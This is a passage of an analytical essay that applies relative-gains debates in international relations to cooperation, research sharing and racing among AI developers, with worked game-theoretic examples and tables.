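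Grieco started from the same insecurity. He thought states worry that today's friend may be tomorrow's enemy, so a deal that helps the friend more could strengthen a future opponent. But when he used game theory, he built this worry directly into the payoffs, so that a partner's lead lowers a state's utility whether or not the partner can use that lead against it.

Grieco thought k varied between states and between partners, so the formula is less like a fixed taste than it looks. He expected k to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an ally, higher in security matters than in economic ones, and higher where a state can easily turn its gains into power. These are all plausible signs of danger, but the formula doesn't show how to calculate k from them. So if a state refuses a deal, a realist can always say that its k must have been high.

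### Powell's alternative

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, held states' preferences fixed and varied the constraints they face. A blog post for students, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, compares this approach to economics. Economists expect a monopolist to behave differently from a firm with many competitors, but they assume that both want to maximise profit. If scholars instead give states different preferences whenever their behaviour differs, they are arguing about assumptions, which no evidence about behaviour can settle.

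The states in Powell's model care only about their own payoffs. They can gain by cooperating economically, but they can also fight, and a state that has gained more than its rival is in a better position to win. If war would do so little damage that a state with an advantage would attack, its rival will refuse a deal that would leave it behind. Cooperation becomes possible again when war would be destructive enough to deter both states, because the rival can then ignore the gap.

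In a smaller example, the court-enforceable agreement from the previous section gives A 4 points a year and B 2, and without it each gets 1. Neither developer minds a gap in gains for its own sake. But they also split a market worth 20 points a year equally, and either can start a fight for all of it, which reduces each side's payoff by c points. They have equal chances of winning if their gains that year are equal, and each point of lead adds 5 percentage points to the leader's chance.

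Under the agreement, A leads by 2 points, so it has a 60% chance of winning a fight. It can expect 12 − c points from fighting, compared with the 10 it already has. If c is below 2, A can credibly threaten to fight, and B does best to hand over 2 − c points to prevent it. B then keeps only c of the 2 points it gained from the agreement. Since B gets 1 point without an agreement, it refuses to sign whenever c is below 1, even though it doesn't care about rank and no fight takes place.

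If fighting has no cost, B behaves as it would under Grieco's formula with k = 1. Each point of lead raises A's chance of winning 20 points by 5 percentage points, so on average A gains 1 point and B loses 1. Here k is the value of what the two can fight over, multiplied by how much a one-point lead raises the chance of winning it. If fighting has a cost, the formula no longer fits, because B can ignore a lead smaller than c, and a larger lead harms B only by the amount above c.

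The same contest also makes cheating more attractive in the original exchange, where sharing is worth 3 points to each and there is no court. A developer that withholds while the other shares leads by 5 points that year, so it can extract another 5 − c points by threatening a fight.

| Cost of fighting (c) | Value to B of the unequal agreement (1 without it) | δ* for the equal exchange |
|---|---|---|
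| 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.50 |

If B's k of 1 is a taste, B rejects the unequal agreement however much fighting costs. If it comes from the contest, the developers can make B willing to sign by raising the cost of fighting or limiting what the winner can take. For example, if they could fight over only half of the market, k would fall to 0.5, and B would only just be willing to sign even if fighting cost nothing.

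However, making conflict more damaging can also make it more likely. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) shows this with a bargaining game. When conflict would do more damage, each side is more willing to give way, which can tempt the other to issue a challenge. Challenges become rarer only once conflict would be very damaging. This problem doesn't arise in the example above because B always knows how much it must concede to prevent a fight, but real rivals can misjudge each other.

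The blog post, following Wagner, also makes the stronger claim that all gains are relative, because states can divide anything they might fight over and a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. It treats the 1993 agreement between China and India to keep their border where it was as a relative loss for India, because India wanted more. The claim seems right for a border or for the 20-point market, but it is wrong for the exchange of findings, which raises both developers from 1 point to 3. Rivals often face both kinds of problem at once, and the gains from one can affect their bargaining power in the other.

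### Grieco's reply and the costs of anarchy

In the exchange that Grieco and colleagues published in 1993, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. A state that has gained more may use its lead without going to war, by getting better terms in the next negotiation or making its partner dependent on it. But these are further dangers, and they don't show that the concern is a taste. The fight in the example could just as well be a price war or an embargo.

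Powell replied by discussing what different assumptions about preferences and constraints are good for. He returned to the subject in a review essay (Powell 1994), which, according to the blog post, argues that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. On this view, how much a state cares about relative gains depends on how secure it is, including whether attack is easier than defence, so a theory should explain the concern instead of assuming it.

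Grieco could accept much of this, since he also expected k to vary with circumstances. But he thought k never reaches zero, because no state can be sure who its future enemies will be. In Powell's model, the concern disappears when fighting would lose a state more than it could gain. This difference often has little effect on cooperation, because a small k is often harmless. B accepts the unequal agreement at any k below 0.5. The two accounts differ more when a state refuses a good deal with a partner that can't hurt it, now or later, because only a taste for relative gains would explain the refusal.

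A danger can also cause losses when nobody acts on it. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) examines what states lose by having no common authority, using a model in which they choose how much to arm as well as whether to attack. Suppose that fighting initially costs A nothing, but that B can raise A's cost by 4 points for every point B spends on defence. If B spends two thirds of a point, A's lead grows to about 2.67 points, but so does its cost of fighting, so A can no longer credibly threaten to attack. B keeps about 1.33 points a year from the unequal agreement, more than the 1 point it would get without it, so it signs. But B spends two thirds of a point every year on a defence that A never tests, and an authority that could forbid the fight would save B that expense.

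This complicates the case for reducing danger through defence. B's spending makes cooperation possible here because it can only protect B. If the same spending also helped B attack, A would have to respond, and both could end up spending more without being any safer.

### A lead that ends the game

So far, an advantage has lasted only a year, and B has stayed in business whatever happened. Now suppose A could use a lead to win a final prize, after which it would never need B again. Each developer still cares only about its own points, and δ is 0.9.

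If A withholds while B shares, A gets 5 points now. With probability q, it wins the prize in the next round, when the prize is worth 100 points, and the game ends. Otherwise B responds by withholding forever, and A gets 1 point in every later round, for a total of 10 when those rounds begin. Withholding is therefore worth

5 + 0.9 × (100q + 10(1 − q)) = 14 + 81q.

Sharing in every round is worth 30 points to A, so the threat of ending cooperation deters A only if q is at most 16/81, or about 0.20. Above that, A does better by cheating even though it doesn't care how its points compare with B's.

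Whether patience helps depends on the prize. The prize could be a single gain of 100 points, or a position that yields 10 points in every later round, which is also worth 100 when δ is 0.9. The table shows the highest q at which the threat still works.

| δ | Single prize of 100 | Position worth 10 a round, forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
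| 0.99 | deters at any q | 0.22 |

A patient enough developer would rather keep the exchange than take a single prize. If the prize is a lasting position, however, patience raises the value of both the prize and the exchange, and the limit never rises above two ninths, or about 0.22. This case seems closer to what people mean by a decisive lead in AI, so encouraging developers to value the future more would be a rather poor way to preserve an agreement.

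The prize undermines trust before it undermines deterrence. Suppose the loser gets nothing once its rival wins the prize, and B might be a developer that always withholds. At δ = 0.9, A's trust threshold is 0.06 without a prize, 0.19 if q is 0.1 and 0.38 if q is 0.15. Sharing first is riskier with a prize because B could use A's finding to win it.

Similarly, according to the blog post, two states are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma if one can eliminate the other. The payoffs may have the right order for a single round, but the usual threat to retaliate in later rounds works only if both players will still be there to carry it out.

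A side that expects to fall behind may also act before its rival's advantage arrives. Powell (2004) argues that bargaining can break down even when both sides have complete information, because one of them will later have reason to break its promises. According to *Recitation 7*, a set of course slides (Gitmez, 2017), no agreement can prevent waste if the amount one side could secure on its own grows between today and the next period by more than both sides together would save by avoiding a fight.

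Suppose the future is worth 100 points in total to A and B if they never fight, while a fight now would leave each with 40. Avoiding the fight saves 20 points. If A expects to secure 65 points from next year on, valued from today, its position will improve by 25, which is more than the 20 saved. Even if A gave B everything this year, B could end up with at most 35, so B does better by fighting now. If A could later secure only 55, its position would improve by 15, and A could offer B up to 45, so they could avoid a fight. One of Gitmez's examples of this logic is rebels who fight while the government is weak because they expect it to become strong.

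Since B has no reason to believe a promise of restraint, A could give up part of what would make it stronger later, such as some of its compute, in advance. Or the two could make the prize less valuable to a winner acting alone. If q is 0.3 in the final-prize example, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the prize falls from 100 points to about 69. Developers might lower the prize this way if each owned a share of the other's future profits. The shares would have to exist before either developer won, and a court would have to protect them afterwards, so this is more plausible for two companies in one country than for two rival states.

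### Evidence from trade between allies and between rivals

If states care about relative gains because they fear a partner's power, they should worry most about rivals that could use a lead against them. Two historical studies suggest that states do not consistently follow this pattern.

In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Michael Mastanduno examined the American response to Japanese industrial policy in fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Japan was an ally that depended on American military protection, so neither government expected a war. Yet many American officials and members of Congress worried that Japan would gain more than the United States. The Bush administration reopened an agreement to develop the FSX fighter with Japan, and obtained firmer guarantees of production work for American companies and limits on the technology Japan would receive. It also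 pressed Japan to let foreign companies compete for government satellite orders. People raised similar concerns about high-definition television, but officials who opposed industrial policy prevailed, and the government took no comparable action.

These cases support Grieco's objection that the concern with relative gains extends beyond the danger of war. They are weaker evidence that the concern was a taste, because American officials feared losing industries that their armed forces relied on, and depending on Japanese suppliers would have been a disadvantage in later bargaining. Hard bargaining of the kind Fearon describes could also explain the FSX case. The television case shows that a concern can be widespread in a government without determining what it does.

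Peter Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) looked at rivals that had much more reason to fear each other. Britain and Germany traded heavily in the years before the First World War, and the United States kept supplying Japan with oil until the summer of 1941. Liberman found that worry about relative gains restricted such trade much less than realists would expect, even though the partners later fought.

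This is a problem for anyone who expects a high k between adversaries. It is also awkward for a simple version of the danger account, because these dangers were real. States may have kept trading because stopping would have lost them their own gains at once, while their rivals might have been able to buy elsewhere. Or their leaders may not have thought a few more years of trade would decide a war. Powell's approach can accommodate both reasons, but unless we measure how usable a lead was before looking at what the state did, "the lead wasn't usable" can explain away any failed prediction as easily as "k was low" can.

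### What would make an AI lead usable

A developer could use an AI lead against its rivals in at least three ways. The first is to capture a market by signing up customers who then find it hard to leave. The developer could keep those customers, their data and the revenue even after its lead in model quality disappeared. This would hurt a rival company but usually leave it able to compete in other products, so it resembles the yearly contest more than a final prize. Rules that let customers move their data and switch suppliers would make such a lead less valuable, even if developers cared just as much about winning.

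Military use could be more dangerous. A state with better AI might find weaknesses in its rival's computer networks, or coordinate its weapons more effectively. The danger depends on whether that state could act before its rival caught up, and whether the rival could still retaliate. A six-month lead in cyberattack would be less frightening to a state whose critical systems and nuclear forces could survive an attack. As in Fearon's model, such protection costs money, and the other side may not be able to tell whether it is meant only for defence.

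The third way is for AI to speed up AI research. Suppose that, on some measure, both developers' systems become twice as capable every six months, and A is six months ahead. A's systems are then twice as capable as B's. If AI speeds up research so much that capability doubles every three months, the same six-month lead makes A's systems four times as capable. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. A can then do far more with the same lead in time. If only A can use its best systems for research, the lead in time may grow as well. In formal models of AI races, a lead often brings a prize, but the value of q for a lead of a given length is an assumption about the technology.

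Public releases provide some evidence of how long technical leads have lasted. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google and Anthropic took about a year to produce models with comparable results on many standard tests. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it reported to be comparable in mathematics and coding. Gan's example of a pause between two countries assumed a six-month lag, which falls between these two leads.

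Neither lead allowed OpenAI to shut out its rivals, which suggests that q was low in both cases. But ChatGPT remained the most widely used chatbot well after other companies had matched the model behind it, so OpenAI turned a temporary technical lead into a more durable commercial one. Release dates are also a poor measure of how far ahead a developer is with unreleased systems. Followers may have caught up partly by studying the leader's products, and a leader could prevent this by keeping its best systems for its own research. And both cases date from a time when people did most of the work of improving AI, so they are weak evidence about leads when AI does much of it.

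## Cooperation among more than two rivals

Suppose a third developer, C, competes with both A and B but takes no part in their deal. If A and B each gain 3 points from the deal and C gains nothing, the gap between A and B stays the same, but both improve their position relative to C. If A cares about its relative position, it now has a reason to sign that it lacked when B was its only rival.

### Snidal's argument about numbers

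Snidal used this point to argue that relative gains matter much less once there are more than two competitors. In a simple version of the argument, each of n developers values its own payoff minus w times the average payoff of its n − 1 rivals. Two of them strike a deal worth g to each, and nobody else's payoff changes. For each partner, only one rival has gained, so the average payoff of its rivals rises by g/(n − 1). The deal is therefore worth

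g × (1 − w/(n − 1)).

If developers care only about position (w = 1), the deal is worth nothing to each partner when there are only two developers, g/2 when there are three, and 3g/4 when there are five.

The partner's payoff now has weight w/(n − 1) instead of w. Substituting this weight into the two-actor formula gives the critical discount factor for the running example. The table shows the results at w = 1.

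| Number of developers | Value of the deal to each partner | δ* | Trust threshold at δ = 0.9 | Loss to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | no level of trust is enough | no outsiders |
| 3 | g/2 | 0.78 | 0.35 | g |
| 5 | 3g/4 | 0.65 | 0.16 | g/2 |
| 10 | 8g/9 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 2g/9 |

Unequal agreements also become easier to reach. Earlier, B refused an agreement that gave A 4 points and B 2 if k was above 0.5, which is equivalent to w being above one third. Among five developers, B's weight on A's payoff is at most a quarter, so B accepts the agreement however much it cares about position. It falls 2 points behind A but moves 1 point ahead of each of the other three.

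### When numbers do not help

The derivation assumes that developers are the same size, worry equally about every rival and keep the benefits of a deal to themselves, and none of these assumptions is safe for AI.

Suppose there are five developers and A gives 80% of its concern to B, dividing the rest among the other three. At w = 1, A needs a δ of 0.92 to keep an exchange with B, but only 0.54 to keep one with any of the others. Relative gains then strongly affect whom A cooperates with but have little effect on whether it cooperates at all. Snidal allowed for this exception when he wrote that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation if a few states are most central. The United States and China are clearly the central states in frontier AI, so the exception may usually apply there.

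Differences in size raise another problem. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) objects to Snidal's result on the grounds that states compare percentage gains and that new states now usually appear because an old one breaks up. Suppose A and B are each worth 100 points, and B splits into two halves of 50. A then makes a deal with one half that is worth 5 points to each. A grows by 5%, its partner by 10% and the other half by nothing, so A's rivals grow by 5% on average. At w = 1 the deal is worth nothing to A, just as an equal deal with B was before the split. A would gain if the partners divided the 10 points in proportion to their size, so Mosher's objection limits Snidal's result without overturning it.

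Snidal's result fails more completely for a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. Suppose a developer publishes a repair at a cost of c, and everyone, including the publisher, gains b. Publishing is worth (1 − w)b − c to the developer, however many developers there are. If all n developers publish, each values the result at (1 − w)(nb − c). With w = 0.5, concern for position halves this value whether there are two developers or twenty. A researcher made a similar objection to Snidal, according to a project description in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The description cites a master's dissertation and gives no proof, but the arithmetic supports the objection in this simple case.

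Another, less obvious assumption is that A values moving ahead of C. Developers might instead mind only falling behind, as in the defensive version of Grieco's formula, with each rival's lead hurting them separately. B would then still refuse the agreement that gives A 4 and B 2 once k is above 0.5, however many outsiders there are.

In a 1993 exchange (Grieco et al., 1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal answered with another proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions Grieco disputed. This strengthens Snidal's claim about the number of states, but a proof can't show how many rivals a real government takes seriously.

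### Punishment in a group

Larger numbers also make it harder to enforce cooperation by threatening to end it. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2014) says that reciprocity may stop working in large groups because members find it harder to track one another's reputations and each has less influence on the rest. Many successful communities have responded by creating central institutions to enforce cooperation, but the developers considered here have no such institution.

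Suppose several developers put their findings into a common pool that works only if everyone contributes. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) reports laboratory experiments on repeated games in which success likewise required every player to cooperate. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.75, A should contribute if it is at least 20% confident that all the others are conditional cooperators. With four partners, that means about 67% confidence in each, because 0.67 to the fourth power is about 0.2. The next table also shows how often false alarms would occur if each member had a 5% chance each year of wrongly appearing to cheat.

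| Members | Confidence needed in each partner | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average time to the first false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 10.3 years |
| 3 | 45% | 14% | 7.0 years |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 4.4 years |
| 10 | 84% | 40% | 2.5 years |

These figures treat the members as independent of one another. If developers tend to cooperate or cheat together, A needs less confidence in each.

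The group could tolerate a few apparent breaches. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) describes players who contribute as long as at least m members contributed in the previous round. If five developers set m at 4, one of them can withhold every year and the other four will still contribute. If they set m at 5, nobody can withhold without ending the pool, but a single mistake also ends it. A member's choice affects what the others do next only when it decides whether the group reaches m.

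Adding members does not always increase the patience that cooperation requires. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) reaches the conclusion in its title using a public good whose benefit the members divide among themselves. If a contribution costs 2 points and produces 3 to divide, the patience that grim trigger requires, δ*, rises from 0.33 with two members to 0.58 with five. But research findings do not run out when more people use them. If a contribution costs 3 points and gives every member 2, δ* falls from 0.5 with two members to about 0.13 with five, because each member stands to lose more if cooperation ends.

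But ending the pool also punishes the members who kept their word, so they may prefer to forgive. *A Theory of International Co-operation*, a paper on self-enforcing treaties, finds that on some problems even three countries can be too many to sustain full cooperation, while on others 200 can sustain it. To see how this can happen in the last example, suppose that after a breach the other members withhold their contributions until the offender has contributed once on its own.

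With two developers, the one that punishes gets 2 points in that round, compared with 1 from mutual cooperation, so it is willing to punish. With three, each punisher gets 2 points instead of 3, and with five, 2 instead of 7. With three or more, the threat is therefore not believable if the group can agree to skip the punishment. It would be believable among 200 countries if each contribution took 299 points from the contributor and gave every country 1.5, because each punisher would get 1.5 points, compared with 1 from full cooperation. But full cooperation would then be hardly worth having. The paper likewise finds that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain global cooperation only when the gains are small.

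A club good, which benefits only those admitted to it, avoids much of this problem. Members can expel a cheat and keep sharing with each other, so they lose only the cheat's findings. They still have to know who cheated. Separate exchanges between pairs would make the cheat easier to identify, but five developers would need ten such exchanges and ten developers would need 45. It also helps little if every partner drops a developer that cheats one of them, because the developer can cheat them all at once, which returns δ* to 0.5.

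### How large a club its members want

Suppose some or all of five developers form a club to share findings, and each member gains 1 point from every other member. The table shows how much a member values clubs of different sizes if it cares equally about all its rivals.

| Members | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1 |
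| 4 | 3 | 1.88 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When w is low, members want every developer in the club. Once w exceeds about 0.57, the members of a four-developer club prefer to leave the fifth out, because they value their lead over it more than its findings. At w = 0.75, the fifth developer values being left out at −2.25. It would therefore transfer points to the members to get in, and about 1.05 points a year, divided among the four, would persuade them to admit it. After the transfer, it values its position at −0.25, which is better than being left out but worse than if the club had never existed.

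States also form clubs for other reasons. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) model a repeated game in which a leading state chooses how much effort to demand from a coalition. The states care only about their own payoffs, so they exclude others to stop them benefiting without contributing, not to get ahead of them. They choose between an open arrangement and a closed one partly by how difficult exclusion is. In trade, for example, a country can deny low tariffs to outsiders only by negotiating many separate treaties, while nobody can deny outsiders the benefits of a stable climate.

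Stone and colleagues find that a very large leader forms a small coalition that contributes a great deal and builds institutions, while a smaller leader forms a broader coalition that contributes less. They treat an institution as an investment that speeds up the game, for example by identifying breaches sooner, which in our notation is a shorter detection lag. Their coalition members all make the same effort, but Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the supposed trade-off between broad and deep agreements comes from requiring identical policies. A broad AI agreement could instead require more of the leading developers than of the rest.

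### Companies inside rival countries

An AI company can have one main rival while its government has another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players in simulated races ended up in contests between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. A two-player model can represent only one of these contests at a time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

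Suppose companies A and B are in one country and companies C and D are in another. A competes mainly with B for customers and staff, so it puts a weight of 0.6 on B's payoff and 0.1 each on C's and D's. Each government values the total payoff of its own companies minus 0.8 times the total payoff of the foreign ones. As before, each member of an exchange gains 1 point from every other member.

| Exchange | Value to A | Value to A's government | Value to the other government |
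|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.4 | 2 | −1.6 |
| A with C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All four together | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A with B, and C with D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A would most like to cooperate with C, but A's government gains least from that exchange. The government prefers an exchange between A and B, which strengthens both of its companies and gives nothing to its rival. It could also enforce a contract between A and B, but not one between A and C. An exclusive domestic exchange may therefore be easier to set up than a universal one, even though A prefers the universal one. The weights are invented, and a company that loses many customers to foreign competitors would value the exchanges differently.

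If the other government responds by organising an exchange between C and D, each government gets 0.4, a third of what it would get from a single exchange among all four. Neither would want to close its exchange first, because it would then get −1.6.

Six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. It is only weak evidence that domestic deals are easier, because companies have little reason to refuse such undemanding terms.

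The argument for exclusive deals does not apply to an agreement to slow down, which is worth more to each member when every rival joins. Suppose there are three developers, each equally concerned about both rivals, and A and B pause while C continues. All three gain 1 point from the lower danger, and C gains 2 more by catching up. The pause is worth 1 − 2w to A, so A refuses it if w exceeds 0.5. If C also pauses and each developer gains 1 point, the agreement is worth 1 − w to A, which is positive at any w below 1. Rivals that care about position may therefore prefer to share research in a small group but to slow down only if everyone does.

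Excluding a developer from safety research can also endanger the members. If C never receives a repair for a dangerous fault, an accident with C's system could harm A and B. They could publish the repair, but Gan points out that published findings also reach foreign rivals. In the example with two countries, A's government would accept publication only if the lower danger was worth more to its own companies than 80% of what the foreign companies gained.

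## Which game AI developers are playing

In most of the examples so far, developers were choosing whether to share research, and the assumed payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 made that choice a Prisoner's Dilemma. People often describe the whole AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma too, in which all developers would be better off if they all took more care, but each does better by rushing, whatever the others do. If that is right, developers need an enforcer or a credible threat of retaliation. If the race is a Stag Hunt, they mainly need to trust each other, and if it is a Deadlock, no agreement to take more care would benefit them all.

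### Five factors that help cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper written at OpenAI, did not commit themselves to one game. In their analysis, a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety, security and social impact at an acceptable level, and defects if it lets that investment fall. If p is the chance it gives to its rival cooperating, it should cooperate when

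pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Each of their five factors changes one term in this formula. High trust means a higher p, shared upside a higher R, low exposure a higher S, low advantage a lower T, and shared downside a lower P. The table shows how the repeated game changes when each payoff in the running example moves half a point in the direction that favors cooperation.

| Factor | Change | δ* | Trust threshold at δ = 0.75 |
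|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Shared upside | R rises to 3.5 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Low exposure | S rises to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Low advantage | T falls to 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Shared downside | P falls to 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

In this example, making mutual defection worse lowers the trust threshold the most, because it reduces what a developer loses by being the only one to cooperate and also increases what both lose if cooperation ends. Convincing both developers that a careless race is dangerous could therefore help more than an equal reduction in what either gains by cheating.

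Askell and colleagues note that trust helps only if the payoffs already form a Stag Hunt, or if repeated play has made the game similar to one.

Askell and colleagues also point out that the race may not be a collective problem. Their analysis assumes that the first company to develop a system gains at least a moderate advantage, but companies that enter later can copy the leader's research and sometimes do better. Drug companies also gain by being first, yet they do not generally compete by neglecting safety. They think this is because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products costly. The law therefore partly determines which game companies play.

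One of their proposals is to correct mistaken beliefs, including an "unwarranted focus on relative gains and losses". This would help if developers exaggerate what a rival could do with a lead. If the rival really could use its lead to shut them out, the focus on relative gains is warranted, and better information might even strengthen it.

### Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt

Suppose developers A and B each decide once whether to build a much more powerful AI system or wait. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds the system first and keeps control of it, that developer gets 10 and the other gets −10. If that developer loses control, both get −90. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

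If the chance of disaster is 5%, building while B waits is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5, to A. That is better than 0, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the chance is 20%, building alone is worth −10, so A prefers to wait if B will, and the game is a Stag Hunt. The game changes at 10%, which is the value of winning (10) divided by that value plus the harm from a disaster (10 + 90).

The payoff for losing the race does not appear in this calculation, so fear of coming second cannot turn this Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does make waiting riskier. At a 20% chance of disaster, A should wait if it is at least 44% confident that B will wait too. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, A would need to be 62% confident.

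Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, players will race no matter how bad the shared disaster would be.

The example shows how this could happen even in a Stag Hunt. If A is sure that B will build, waiting does not reduce the chance of disaster and only guarantees that A comes second if all goes well. The −90 is equally likely whether or not A builds, so it does not affect A's choice. A worse disaster makes it more attractive for both to wait, but a developer that is certain its rival will build still has no reason to wait.

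It therefore matters a great deal what each expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a government, usually that of the United States, should try to reach artificial general intelligence before anyone else. It finds that this view rests partly on the assumption that some other actor is already racing or is likely to. That assumption would be unnecessary in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a government would do better by building even if everyone else waited. People who rely on the assumption seem to be describing a Stag Hunt, and their argument would weaken if the other side could show that it was waiting.

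So far we have assumed that the chance of disaster is the same whether one developer builds or both do. If the two cut corners to beat each other, the chance could be higher when both build, and that difference can produce two more games.

| Chance of disaster if one builds | Chance if both build | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
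| 20% | 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag Hunt |
| 5% | 20% | 5 | 0 | −18 | −14 | Chicken |
| 20% | 40% | −10 | 0 | −36 | −26 | Harmony |

In the Chicken case, each developer wants to build alone but would rather let its rival win than race against it. In the Harmony case, waiting is better whatever the rival does. A Deadlock is also possible. For example, if losing the race carried no penalty and the chance of disaster were always 5%, racing would be worth 0.25 to each developer on average, slightly more than it would get if neither built.

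Which game developers are playing depends on how likely a disaster is when one developer builds, how bad it would be compared with the value of winning, and how much racing adds to the danger. Nobody has measured any of these, so developers have to act on their beliefs, which may differ. Suppose developer A thinks the chance of disaster is 5%, developer B thinks it is 20%, and both think the chance is the same however many developers build. A will build whether or not B does. B would wait if A did, but if B knows what A believes, it will build too. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that when companies disagree about risk, the cautious ones will expect the others to exploit their restraint.

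A concern for relative gains makes a Prisoner's Dilemma more likely. Winning puts a developer 20 points ahead of its rival, while a disaster hurts both equally and creates no gap between them. The more a developer cares about the gap, the less weight it gives to disaster. The next table gives the chance of disaster below which the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming the chance is the same whether one or both developers build.

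| Harm from disaster compared with the value of winning | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 25% | 44% |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 3% | 7% |

If the chance of disaster is 20% and the harm is nine times the value of winning, two developers that care only about their own results would be in a Stag Hunt. The same developers would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma if w were 0.5. Relative gains matter much less if both developers think a disaster would be almost infinitely worse than losing.

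Developers may also play different games over different issues. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers developers that want their future AI systems to bargain with each other without ending up in a destructive conflict. The developers could agree on compatible ways of training the systems, or build a single system together. Each would prefer any such agreement to none, but they may want different terms. Game theorists call this game Bach or Stravinsky, after two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

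Once the developers agree, neither gains by breaking the terms, so they need no enforcer. Before they agree, repetition can still cause the delay that Fearon described, because each may hold out for its preferred terms.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's one-shot race

In the examples above, the developers could not choose how carefully to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, made that the central decision. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises the model's rules. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the system first, and a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0.

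The model also includes "enmity", e, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Enmity acts like a weight on relative gains, because the same safe system is worth less to a team when a rival owns it. It is closest to the defensive version of Grieco's formula, in which a gap in gains lowers a player's payoff only when that player is behind. Like Grieco's k, enmity could represent either dislike of the rival or fear of what the rival would do with the system.

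Suppose there are two teams, A leads B by 0.2 in capability, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, B could win with a level just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to B. Letting A win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so B would cut its safety and overtake. If A chose 0.4 instead, B would have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less than the 0.2 it would get by letting A win. The highest safety level A can choose without being overtaken is therefore 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

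In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, A could be completely safe. With the original lead and an e of 1, its safety would fall to 0.2. Askell and colleagues therefore cite the model to support the claim that leaders take more risks when a competitor is close behind.

More teams usually mean a closer race. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The next table gives the resulting chance of disaster. In the no-information columns, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level, 1/(ne) for n teams, capped at 1.

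| Enmity (e) | Two teams, no information | Two teams, full information | Five teams, no information | Five teams, full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% | 20% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |

Greater enmity and additional teams both increase the risk here. More surprisingly, so does information about where teams stand. A team without that information can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, whereas a leader that knows its rival is close has to make the cut to stay ahead. Leaders that know they are far ahead can take fewer risks with safety, but in these examples that doesn't happen often enough to compensate.

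This is consistent with Keohane's argument that information helps states cooperate, because there is no agreement here to monitor. It is another reason for inspectors to reveal little beyond whether a developer is complying.

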